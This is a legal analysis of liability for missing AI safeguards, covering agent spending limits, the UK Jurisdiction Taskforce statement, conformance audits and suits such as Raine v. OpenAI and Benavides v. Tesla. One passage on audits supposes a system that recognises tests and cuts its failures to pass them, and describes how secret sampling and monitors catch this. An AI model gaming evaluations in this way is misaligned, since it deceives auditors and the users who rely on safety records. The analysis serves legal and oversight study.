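### Who could have provided the safeguard

A model may pass from its developer to an application builder, which turns it into a product, and then to a deployer before it reaches the person it harms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about flaws that someone earlier in the chain has found. For example, a school that gives its pupils a chatbot knows their ages, while the developer knows how often the model fails self-harm tests.

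*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accident law, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 200 companies build agents on the same model, and each could spend $20,000 on a filter against hijacking, for a total of $4 million. If the developer could build an equally good filter into the model for $1 million, the developer should provide it. But the developer doesn't know each customer's spending limit, so someone else has to enforce that. Where several parties can each reduce the harm, all of them need to bear some liability, because a company that never pays has little reason to invest in safety.

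Courts also ask whom a standard was written for. Hurwitz and Lu describe *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, in which an Ohio court excluded a hammer safety standard that the defence offered as evidence of the user's misuse, because jurors might have thought the standard legally bound the user. In *Brown v. Crown Equipment* (2006), a rule requiring employers to train equipment operators was poor evidence that an operator had been careless. Guidance on how hospitals should supervise AI would similarly be weak evidence against the company that trained the model. However, some courts have admitted workplace rules as evidence against manufacturers when the rules concerned a product's own safety features.

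A company can also change its role. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when a company removes the guardrails from a developer's model, responsibility should move from the developer towards that company and its users. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider.

More than one company may be at fault. The 2026 law that replaced Colorado's AI Act assigns developers and deployers relative shares of fault in certain discrimination cases, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports. An injured person may struggle to prove those shares without knowing what happened inside each company. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, which makes each contributor pay for its share of the clean-up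 and puts the burden of proof on any contributor that disputes its share.

### Logging and approving an agent's payments

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of a safeguard that depends on several parties. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiations, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it commits the company to more than $10,000.

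| Party | What it can do | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask before it commits money | The buyer's spending limit |
| Application builder | Check the current limit before each commitment, request approval and log both | Whether the buyer needs the servers |
| Deployer (the buyer) | Set the limit, choose an approver and review the logs | Why the model preferred one seller |
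| User (the employee who approves) | Compare the deal with what the company wanted | Whether the agent's memory or search tool is faulty |

The application builder could have prevented this purchase most easily, by making the agent recheck the limit before it completed the purchase. The buyer made the original mistake but corrected it in the right place. The marketplace could also help by giving buyers a cooling-off period.

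The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open specification for recording this kind of authority. In the newer version, an "open" mandate sets limits such as a budget, and a "closed" mandate authorises a specific amount for a finished order. Together they leave a trail that others can check. An early version also provided for an expiry time and for the agent to restate the user's request in its own words, so that the user could spot any misunderstanding. Payment networks still have to decide who should bear a loss, but these records help them do so.

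An approval step at payment can also come too late. Sebastian Heyneman's agent had already agreed to the Davos sponsorship before anyone asked him for money. The application builder therefore needs to require approval before the agent makes a promise, as well as before it pays.

Logs have to cover more than the agent's final answer. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) describes how an agent could value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing. Only the seller's terms and the payment record would reveal the waste. If the agent paid by blockchain transfer, a log could prove the loss, but neither the log nor a corrected answer would recover the money.

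The person who approves a payment can get too much of the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that this person is exposed to liability while the designer of a faulty memory or search layer is not. According to Computer Weekly, Singapore's technology regulator has also warned that people over-trust automated systems that have worked well before. An approval is good evidence that the user accepted the price on the screen, but much weaker evidence that they could have noticed a hidden fault.

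### The UK Legal Statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, applies existing English law to accidental harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this Legal Statement on 7 July 2026. It is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to find it persuasive. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the taskforce says that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements.

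The taskforce expects companies in the supply chain to divide liability mainly through contracts. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* warns that this can leave application builders in a "squeezed middle". A builder might promise its customers compensation for errors but fail to get the same promise from the much larger company that supplies its model. Where no contract applies, as with an injured bystander, liability usually depends on negligence law.

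In its analysis of negligence, the taskforce distinguishes narrow applications from general-purpose models. A company that makes a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses it could not foresee. Deployers also have responsibilities. If a business puts a chatbot on its website, a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

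The taskforce compares the developer of a model that a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable for a stabbing. The developer would be liable only in unusual cases, such as when the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have used its power to prevent the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. The comparison is also weak because a company that hosts a model can monitor its use, which is the same problem as with Ball's comparison with electricity.

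An injured person's own carelessness can reduce the damages but never eliminate them. The Statement's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

### Children, professional advice and the power to act

Some harms are more likely and more severe when a chatbot's users include children. Suppose that each year, age estimation would cost a company $2 million and prevent an average of $40 of harm for each child who uses the service. Under the Hand formula, it becomes worthwhile once more than 50,000 children use the service. Terms of service that require users to be adults don't change that threshold. A company that can see children using its product, or knows from surveys that they use similar ones, will struggle to argue that their presence was unforeseeable.

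An average safety score can hide the danger to children. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a system that fails in 15% of tasks for a group that makes up 1% of its use, and in 2% of tasks for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is only 2.13%. In a random test of 400 tasks, this system has an 85% chance of being cleared against a 5% limit, because the sample will contain only about four tasks from the smaller group. An auditor would need 312 tasks from that group to test it reasonably, which would take a random sample of about 31,200. A company that can identify children's conversations could test 312 of them directly, so estimating users' ages also reduces the testing needed to find out whether children are safe.

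People who rely on medical or legal advice often can't check it, and a mistake can harm their health or lose them their case. The Statement says professionals should investigate an AI tool before using it, understand its limits and check its output. A&O Shearman adds that professionals may breach their duty by hiding their use of AI from a client or putting confidential information into an insecure system. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot record their prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it.

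A patient harmed by an error that a careful clinician could not detect might still have a claim against the hospital. English hospitals have a "non-delegable" duty to keep patients safe, so an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step. The trust could then try to recover some of the money from the tool's developer. It is harder for the patient to sue the developer directly under strict product liability, because the current law probably covers a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot sold purely as software. The Law Commission, the government's law reform body, is reviewing this difference, which has little to do with how dangerous each product is.

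An agent that can act without approval needs more safeguards than one that only gives advice, because nobody can reject a bad action before it does damage. The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, much would depend on what the AI could do and how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it.

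The taskforce's lenient treatment of general-purpose models may not suit risks that developers can foresee. A developer may not foresee that a customer will use its model to buy server hardware, but it can easily foresee that an agent with access to money will sometimes spend too much. A court could therefore expect the developer to provide ways to limit spending and require approval, even if the court expects the application builder to choose the settings.

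### When failing to use AI is negligent

The standard of care can also require a professional to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the Statement's three examples:

- A radiologist does without an affordable AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours.
- An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a set of transactions too large for people to review.
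- A solicitor with a huge number of documents to review doesn't suggest that the client consider an AI tool.

These resemble the tugboats without radios, but English law gives professionals more protection than Judge Hand gave the tugs' owner. Under the Bolam test, the radiologist could argue in defence that a responsible body of radiologists also works without the system, provided their reasons are logical. A&O Shearman expects liability mainly where the choice of tool could make a major difference. The patient would also have to prove that the system would probably have found the tumour and that finding it would have prevented some of the harm.

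Anyone with a duty to use AI must still supervise it. If a hospital's system finds more tumours than its radiologists do, a radiologist could harm patients by routinely overruling it or by accepting every answer. The hospital would need evidence about when human review improves the result.

### What people knew and what they could build

A safeguard may have been possible before anyone knew it was needed, so courts separate what a company knew, or should have known, from what was technically feasible.

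The difference matters when a standard comes out later, as in two cases Hurwitz and Lu describe. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to support the claim that a more stable design had been feasible.

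Suppose a chatbot contributes to a user's suicide in March. A competitor launches crisis detection in June, and a standards body recommends it in December. If the competitor's detector relied on methods available in March, its launch helps show that the first company could have built one too. Neither event proves that the first company knew about the danger in March, so the user's family would need earlier evidence of that, such as complaints, test results or published research.

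Old criticism can mislead a court too. In *Norris v. Excel Industries* (2015), a court gave no weight to a 1974 government report criticising an earlier version of the standard that applied to the product. A test of a chatbot's 2024 version might similarly reveal little about its 2026 version, unless both have the same flaw.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating developers as aware of any risk flagged in their own AI's logs or risk assessments. This would stop companies from ignoring those warnings. But a developer whose system records thousands of trivial warnings a day would be treated as aware of nearly every risk, and might respond by logging less. English courts can partly address this by drawing conclusions against a defendant whose failure to keep records made it harder to establish what caused an injury. A court would still have to decide which warnings a reasonable company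 would have noticed.

### Later fixes and changing models

A company that fixes its chatbot after an injury may worry that the fix will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits this risk in American federal courts. An injured person can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a product defect, but can use it to prove that the measure was feasible if the company disputes that. Suppose a user is injured in March and the company launches a crisis detector in April. If the company claims that detection was impossible in March, the user can point to the April launch. If the company accepts that detection was possible but argues that it wasn't worth the cost, the court will usually keep the launch from the jury.

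The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question. If a second user is hurt in May, the rule doesn't cover the April detector in that user's case, and the family could ask why the detector failed or why the company had not yet given it to everyone. Federal courts also generally don't apply the rule to changes made by someone else, so the competitor's June launch could still be evidence.

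The taskforce suggests that, under English law, an application builder that has sent out safety updates is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman recognises that this might discourage builders from fixing their products, but argues that withholding a fix is probably riskier. Without the update, more people might get hurt, and if a court found a duty anyway, withholding the update could breach it.

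Frequent updates leave a court with several possible dates for judging safeguards. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, an application builder adds it to a companion chatbot in March, the developer weakens a filter in May, and a user is hurt in June after months of conversations. In a negligence case, the court could judge each decision by what the company knew at the time, using January for the training and May for the weaker filter. It could also ask whether either company missed a warning before June.

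How long a company remains responsible for updating a model may depend on who controls the updates. A developer that hosts its model can change it for every customer at once. If a deployer has downloaded its own copy, the developer can publish a fix but can't install it, so the deployer's responsibility to update may continue long after the developer can do anything practical.

### Safety records that expire

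deVadoss proposes a way to fix both the version and the date. A deployer would file a conformance record for one exact configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools and memory. The record would state the highest acceptable failure rate, the mix of situations in which the system will work, when the claim expires, and what will replace the system if it has to stop. For example, a system with a 5% limit could pass a 400-task audit with no more than 11 failures. The deployer would then monitor it until the expiry date, and any change to the configuration would require a new record.

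If regulations required these records, running the system after its expiry date without a new audit, or continuing to run it after an alarm, would itself be a breach under the rule of negligence per se. deVadoss compares this to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while its operator maintains the aircraft properly.

Ignoring an alarm shows more carelessness than letting a record expire, because the alarm is fresh evidence that the system may be failing. A company whose record expired yesterday may be running the same system as before, and could argue, as in *Brown v. Shyne*, that lacking the paperwork doesn't prove it was negligent. If the overdue audit would have cleared the system, the delay did not cause the injury.

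Frequent updates would make the scheme expensive and less reliable. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of audits, which would cover less than six months for a chatbot that changed every week. When auditors repeated the same test each round, they wrongly cleared at least one version right at the failure limit in 23% of simulations. Halving the permitted chance of error after each round reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A regulator could exempt minor changes, but someone would have to decide which changes were minor.

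A system might also behave better when it recognises a test. In one calculation, a system that failed in 6% of real tasks had a 74% chance of passing against the 5% limit if it recognised every test and cut its failures by 60%. Its chance fell to 0.2% when auditors secretly selected real tasks and checked them afterwards. Even then, the lack of an alarm from the monitor would not prove that the system was still safe. The monitor always raised an alarm when the simulated failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, after an average of 55 tasks, but it did so in only 45% of runs when the rate rose to 8%. These figures come from simulations and calculations, not tests of real AI systems.

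Stopping a system after an alarm can also do harm. In one simulation, withdrawing a failing system reduced the average number of failures from about 220 to 41, but total loss still increased when each task done by the replacement added a fifth as much loss as a failure. A hospital that switched off a diagnostic tool might avoid the tool's errors but delay treatment for every patient. If the hospital had evidence that stopping would have been more dangerous, a court might excuse it for keeping the tool running, as New York's highest court excused the pedestrians in *Tedla v. Ellman*.

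## How courts and regulators judge a missing safeguard

Once a court has a baseline that fits the company, the use and the date, it can judge whether a departure from that baseline makes the company liable. Judges have no fixed checklist, but the argument usually covers five steps:

1. Identify the baseline: which safeguard should the company have had, and why?
2. Establish the departure: was the safeguard missing or broken at the time?
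3. Look for an equivalent: did another measure do the same job?
4. Ask what the company knew, or should have known, about the risk.
5. Ask whether the safeguard would have prevented the harm.

A regulator can often act against a dangerous practice without proving that it caused a particular person's injury, so this proof matters mainly when someone sues for compensation.

### A companion chatbot without crisis detection

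Suppose a company offers adults in California a companion chatbot without crisis detection, which is software that checks messages for signs that a user may be suicidal. The company has trained its model to suggest professional help and has listed crisis lines in the settings menu. In June 2026, a man who has talked to the chatbot about suicide for three weeks takes his own life, and his family sues.

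The family first has to describe the missing safeguard precisely, because a court can't compare the chatbot with "better safety features". They propose a detector that checks every message for suicidal thoughts and shows a crisis line's number when it finds them. California's SB 243 supports their case because it has required a protocol for such referrals since January 2026. The detector's cost also supports their case. If it costs $300,000 a year and prevents one death every two years, it passes the Hand formula even if a court values a life at only $1 million. If the man had died in 2025, the family would have had to rely on the cost and on other companies' practice.

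The departure is easy to prove here because the company never had a detector. If the company had used one that failed during long conversations, the family would need logs of the man's own chats to prove the departure.

The company will say that its trained model was an equivalent measure. Suppose the model suggests help in 60% of test conversations about suicide, while a detector would catch 90%. The model is then a partial substitute at best, and the menu adds little for a person who isn't looking for help. A company whose staff reviewed conversations quickly and reliably might have a better argument for doing without a detector.

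To show that the company knew of the risk, the family can point to 40 earlier complaints about conversations on suicide. Nobody at the company knew about this man, but that is a poor excuse when a detector was the obvious way to find out. The complaints would not, however, prove that the company knew its chatbot might encourage violence. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Seeborg noted in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal wrongful-death suit, that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

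Causation is the family's biggest problem. If the detector would have noticed 90% of conversations like his, and seeing the crisis line's number would save 30% of people in his position, it had a 27% chance of saving him. The family must show that it probably would have saved him, so they lose on these figures alone. The detector was still clearly worth its cost under the Hand formula, which counts the lives saved among all users rather than one man's chance of survival. Evidence about him could change the result, for example if he had twice called a crisis line when a friend gave him the number. Some states compensate people for a lost chance of survival, but mainly in medical cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, also predicts that negligence claims against chatbot companies will depend on causation.

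### When a company breaks its own policy

Scott Winters, a pastor, alleges that ChatGPT gave him personal medical advice for months, including advice to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. In July 2025, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, accuses OpenAI of cutting short its established safety testing to release the model in May 2024, and of telling the public that ChatGPT could identify users in a medical crisis and encourage them to get professional help.

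In negligence cases such as *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, American courts usually treat a company's internal policy as evidence, not as the legal standard. A policy can show that the company knew about a risk and thought the safeguard practical. But a policy may also require more than reasonable care does, and if companies were liable whenever they fell short of their own policies, they would have a reason to write less demanding ones.

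Suppose a chatbot company's policy requires staff to review suicide alerts within 10 minutes, and they take 25. If a careful company could take up to 30, the delay violates the policy but not the standard of care. If the user died five minutes after the alert, even a review at the 10-minute limit would have come too late.

A company that publicly promises a safeguard can also face a claim for deception if the safeguard is missing. The court would then decide whether the company misled people, and may not have to decide whether the safeguard was necessary. A company that never claimed to have crisis detection could defeat a deception claim and still be negligent for leaving it out.

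Winters could also use ChatGPT's own earlier behaviour as a baseline. He alleges that in October 2024 it told him to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh, but that such disclaimers became rarer as his conversations grew longer. If he is right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the disclaimers were impractical. He would still have to show that the missing disclaimers would have made him seek treatment or move around more.

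### The proposed malfunction rule

If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, many courts let a jury infer a defect from the malfunction, so the injured driver may not have to identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence claims over AI. It would apply when a system does something that would break an important law or norm if a human did it, such as theft or deceit. The injured person could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

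For example, if an agent moved a customer's savings into a stranger's account, the customer would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The rule would be less help to the family in the companion chatbot example. Ordinary people usually have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, so the rule might not cover a chatbot that merely failed to respond to a crisis, though it would be more likely to cover one that urged the man to kill himself.

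The argument for the rule is that outsiders often can't find the cause of a failure, and even developers may not know it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in 2025 that nobody could explain precisely why a generative AI system makes the choices it does. The EU's new presumptions of defect address the same difficulty.

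Brakes rarely fail on a new car unless someone has made a mistake, but a carefully built AI model may still misbehave occasionally. How strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness depends on how much more often careless developers' models misbehave. Suppose careful developers' models handle nine-tenths of all conversations and commit a serious wrong once in 10 million conversations. If careless developers' models do so ten times as often, they commit just over half of all such wrongs. If they do so only three times as often, they commit a quarter, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the malfunction alone would usually be mistaken.

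The developer could answer with records of its testing and safeguards, so the rule would give developers a reason to keep those records. It would also give them a reason to settle, because more claims would reach a jury.

### How far the real cases have got

Few cases so far have decided what safeguards a company needed. A complaint contains only allegations. When a company asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge usually assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would allow the claim. A settlement ends the case before a court decides what was needed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court did rule on negligence, but only that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done.

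| Case | Alleged gap in safeguards | Baseline | Company's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Age checks and content controls | A safer design for the app | The app is a service and its output is speech | Settled after a preliminary ruling |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Stopping conversations about self-harm | OpenAI's blocking of copyright requests | ChatGPT urged the user to get help and did not cause his death | Undecided |
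| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Effective guardrails, testing and age checks | OpenAI's public safety claims | Too early for a formal answer in mid-October 2026 | Undecided |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | Alerting the police | What OpenAI's staff already knew | The account did not meet its threshold for a referral | No trial yet |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Driver monitoring and limits on where Autopilot works | A safer design and better warnings | The driver caused the crash | Verdict against Tesla |
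| Grok's sexualised images | Blocks on sexualised edits of real people | Online safety laws | xAI restricted the feature | Investigations and private suits |
| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Accuracy tests, staff training and monitoring | The federal ban on unfair practices | Rite Aid disputed the allegations | Settled with an order |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for less than a year, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Garcia blamed the app's design, partly because it didn't check users' ages or offer a way to exclude indecent content.

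Character Technologies argued that the app was a service, which would take it outside product liability law, and that users had a constitutional right to receive what its characters said. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that she treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, reports that she kept the company's founders and Google in the case too.

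The distinction between design and expression favours claims about specific safeguards. A claim that an app lacks an age check is clearly about its design, whereas a claim about something a character said may be about expression. Crisis detection is harder to classify because it is a design feature that responds to what users and characters say.

The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a careful company would have checked Sewell's age or whether an age check would have saved him. The ruling helps other families get past a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that any of the safeguards Garcia wanted were necessary.

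### Raine and the other San Francisco cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious Adam's conversations were but let them continue (Fortune, 2025). The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, describes a tenfold increase in self-harm flags on his account in its *Litigation Case Study*.

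OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

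The copyright comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, but weaker evidence that it should have, because refusing to reproduce a song does no harm, while cutting off a suicidal teenager might. The family would have a stronger case if they could show that a different response, such as bringing in a trained person, was feasible and safer.

The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can present them as a safeguard that worked as intended, and the family can reply that after dozens of them had no effect, OpenAI had reason to try something stronger. In August 2025, OpenAI said that some safeguards might not activate during longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). That supports the claim that there was a gap, but OpenAI said it after Adam had died, so the family would need other evidence of when the company learned about the problem.

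American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. Courts make exceptions, including for people the defendant had a special duty to protect. The Raines may have to persuade a court to extend one of these exceptions to a chatbot company, or to hold that an ordinary duty of care is enough when the product allegedly encouraged the suicide.

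In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of them. Of those eight, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four included claims of negligence per se. Those four can't rely on SB 243 because the events behind them happened before it took effect.

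By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias talked about suicide. SB 243 was in force by then, but to use it, his father would have to show that ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and that the law protects a user in Lebanon.

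The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If the court calls it a service, the families may lose their design-defect claims and depend more on proving negligence. Neither answer would establish which safeguards ChatGPT needed. The National Law Review expects the internal evidence the parties exchange to reveal more about which safeguards were feasible.

Parents in North Carolina have brought a similar case against Google in state court. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that their 13-year-old daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with Google's AI for months on a school laptop before the school told them. They accuse Google of adding AI to school products without fair warning. In early November 2026, Google turned its AI tools off by default for school accounts. This suggests the safer default was technically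 easy to implement, although rules on later fixes may limit how the parents can use the change as evidence.

### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers. Florida had sued in June, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so.

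The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good reason that its products were safe. They allege that some guardrails are easy to get around, that OpenAI tested its models too little, and that it collected children's data without doing enough to find out who was a child. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

The states therefore mainly judge OpenAI against what it told the public, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app. They also cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. This approach avoids some of the Raines' difficulties, because a state can usually challenge a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular death.

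Courts often treat vague praise of a product as opinion, which makes it hard to challenge as deceptive. A claim that a chatbot blocks a particular kind of request is much easier to test than a claim that it is "trustworthy". An age rating falls in between. OpenAI can argue that a 13+ rating describes the intended audience, but the states can argue that parents read it as a judgement about safety.

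Nine state courts could now reach different conclusions on similar facts. If the states win on deception alone, OpenAI could comply by improving its safeguards or by making more modest claims about them. Only a court order or settlement that named particular safeguards would set a baseline for the product.

### When a company should alert the police

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the account did not meet the company's threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Families of the victims have sued, arguing that OpenAI should have alerted the police.

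The law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. An important exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Courts have not settled whether a similar duty applies to a company whose chatbot millions of people confide in.

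False alarms are a much bigger problem for such a company than for a therapist. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector that flags 90 of them and one in 10,000 other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 reports to the police would concern a real attacker, and thousands of innocent people could face an investigation over something they typed in private.

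That is a strong argument against reporting every automated flag. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge because people had already reviewed the account, so the relevant error rate is the reviewers'. OpenAI's threshold may also have been too high. A threat can be credible without being imminent, and the police might have learned things about the shooter that OpenAI couldn't. OpenAI later loosened its criteria and said it would report the same account under the new ones. This suggests that a lower threshold was practical, though it doesn't necessarily show that the old one was unreasonable in June 2025.

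OpenAI's best argument that it took an equivalent measure is that it banned the shooter's account. But the shooter later opened a second one, and a ban can't prevent an attack that doesn't depend on ChatGPT. To prove causation, the families would have to show that a report eight months earlier would probably have led the police to stop the shooting.

The widow of a victim of the 2025 Florida State University shooting alleges that OpenAI either ignored warning signs in the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT or never set up measures to recognise them, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepts that argument without considering whether OpenAI should have been monitoring for warning signs,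 companies that monitor less would be safer from lawsuits than companies that monitor more.

A company can less easily claim ignorance once someone has warned it about a particular user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she feared would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which normally covers acts such as lending a car to someone obviously drunk. OpenAI said it suspended his account when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The temporary order was meant to protect her and did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

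### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has decided a comparable question about cars. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend.

Benavides's family argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and done more to check that drivers were paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended both kinds of safeguard to manufacturers in 2017. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system.

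Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the 0-to-5 scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses to classify driving automation. At Level 2, the driver must supervise the car all the time. The scale describes how people and machines divide the work of driving, but it sets no minimum for safety. Showing that Autopilot was correctly labeled Level 2 therefore doesn't rebut the family's argument that Tesla should have expected drivers to stop supervising.

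In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, which consisted of $200 million in punitive damages plus its 33% share of $129 million in compensation. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

The verdict is relevant to OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine*. The driver was mostly to blame, but that did not excuse the manufacturer for lacking safeguards against exactly this kind of mistake. But the verdict has limited value as a baseline. The claims were for defective design and inadequate warnings, so the jury did not decide what reasonable care required. It also did not have to say which safeguard would have made the car safe enough, and other courts don't have to follow its conclusion.

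### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on X. Regulators could act without waiting for an injured person to sue. In January 2026, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, began investigating whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service and had taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images from users. The European Commission began a similar inquiry under its law on large online platforms, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

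xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. This was a poor substitute for blocking the images, because a customer who paid could still make one. It then announced a block on editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. The speed of the change suggests that a block was feasible, although regulators would have to test how well it worked.

Causation is simpler here than in the suicide cases. A filter that blocked requests to undress a woman in a photograph would have prevented that image, whatever anyone did afterwards. xAI could argue that the user would have gone to another tool, but a regulator enforcing a duty to assess and reduce risk does not need to determine what one user would have done.

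Women depicted in the images have also brought a proposed class action in California. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas. The ruling did not address what safeguards Grok should have had.

### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined safeguards for an AI system in an earlier case. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some shops to identify people it suspected of theft. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they stopped and searched.

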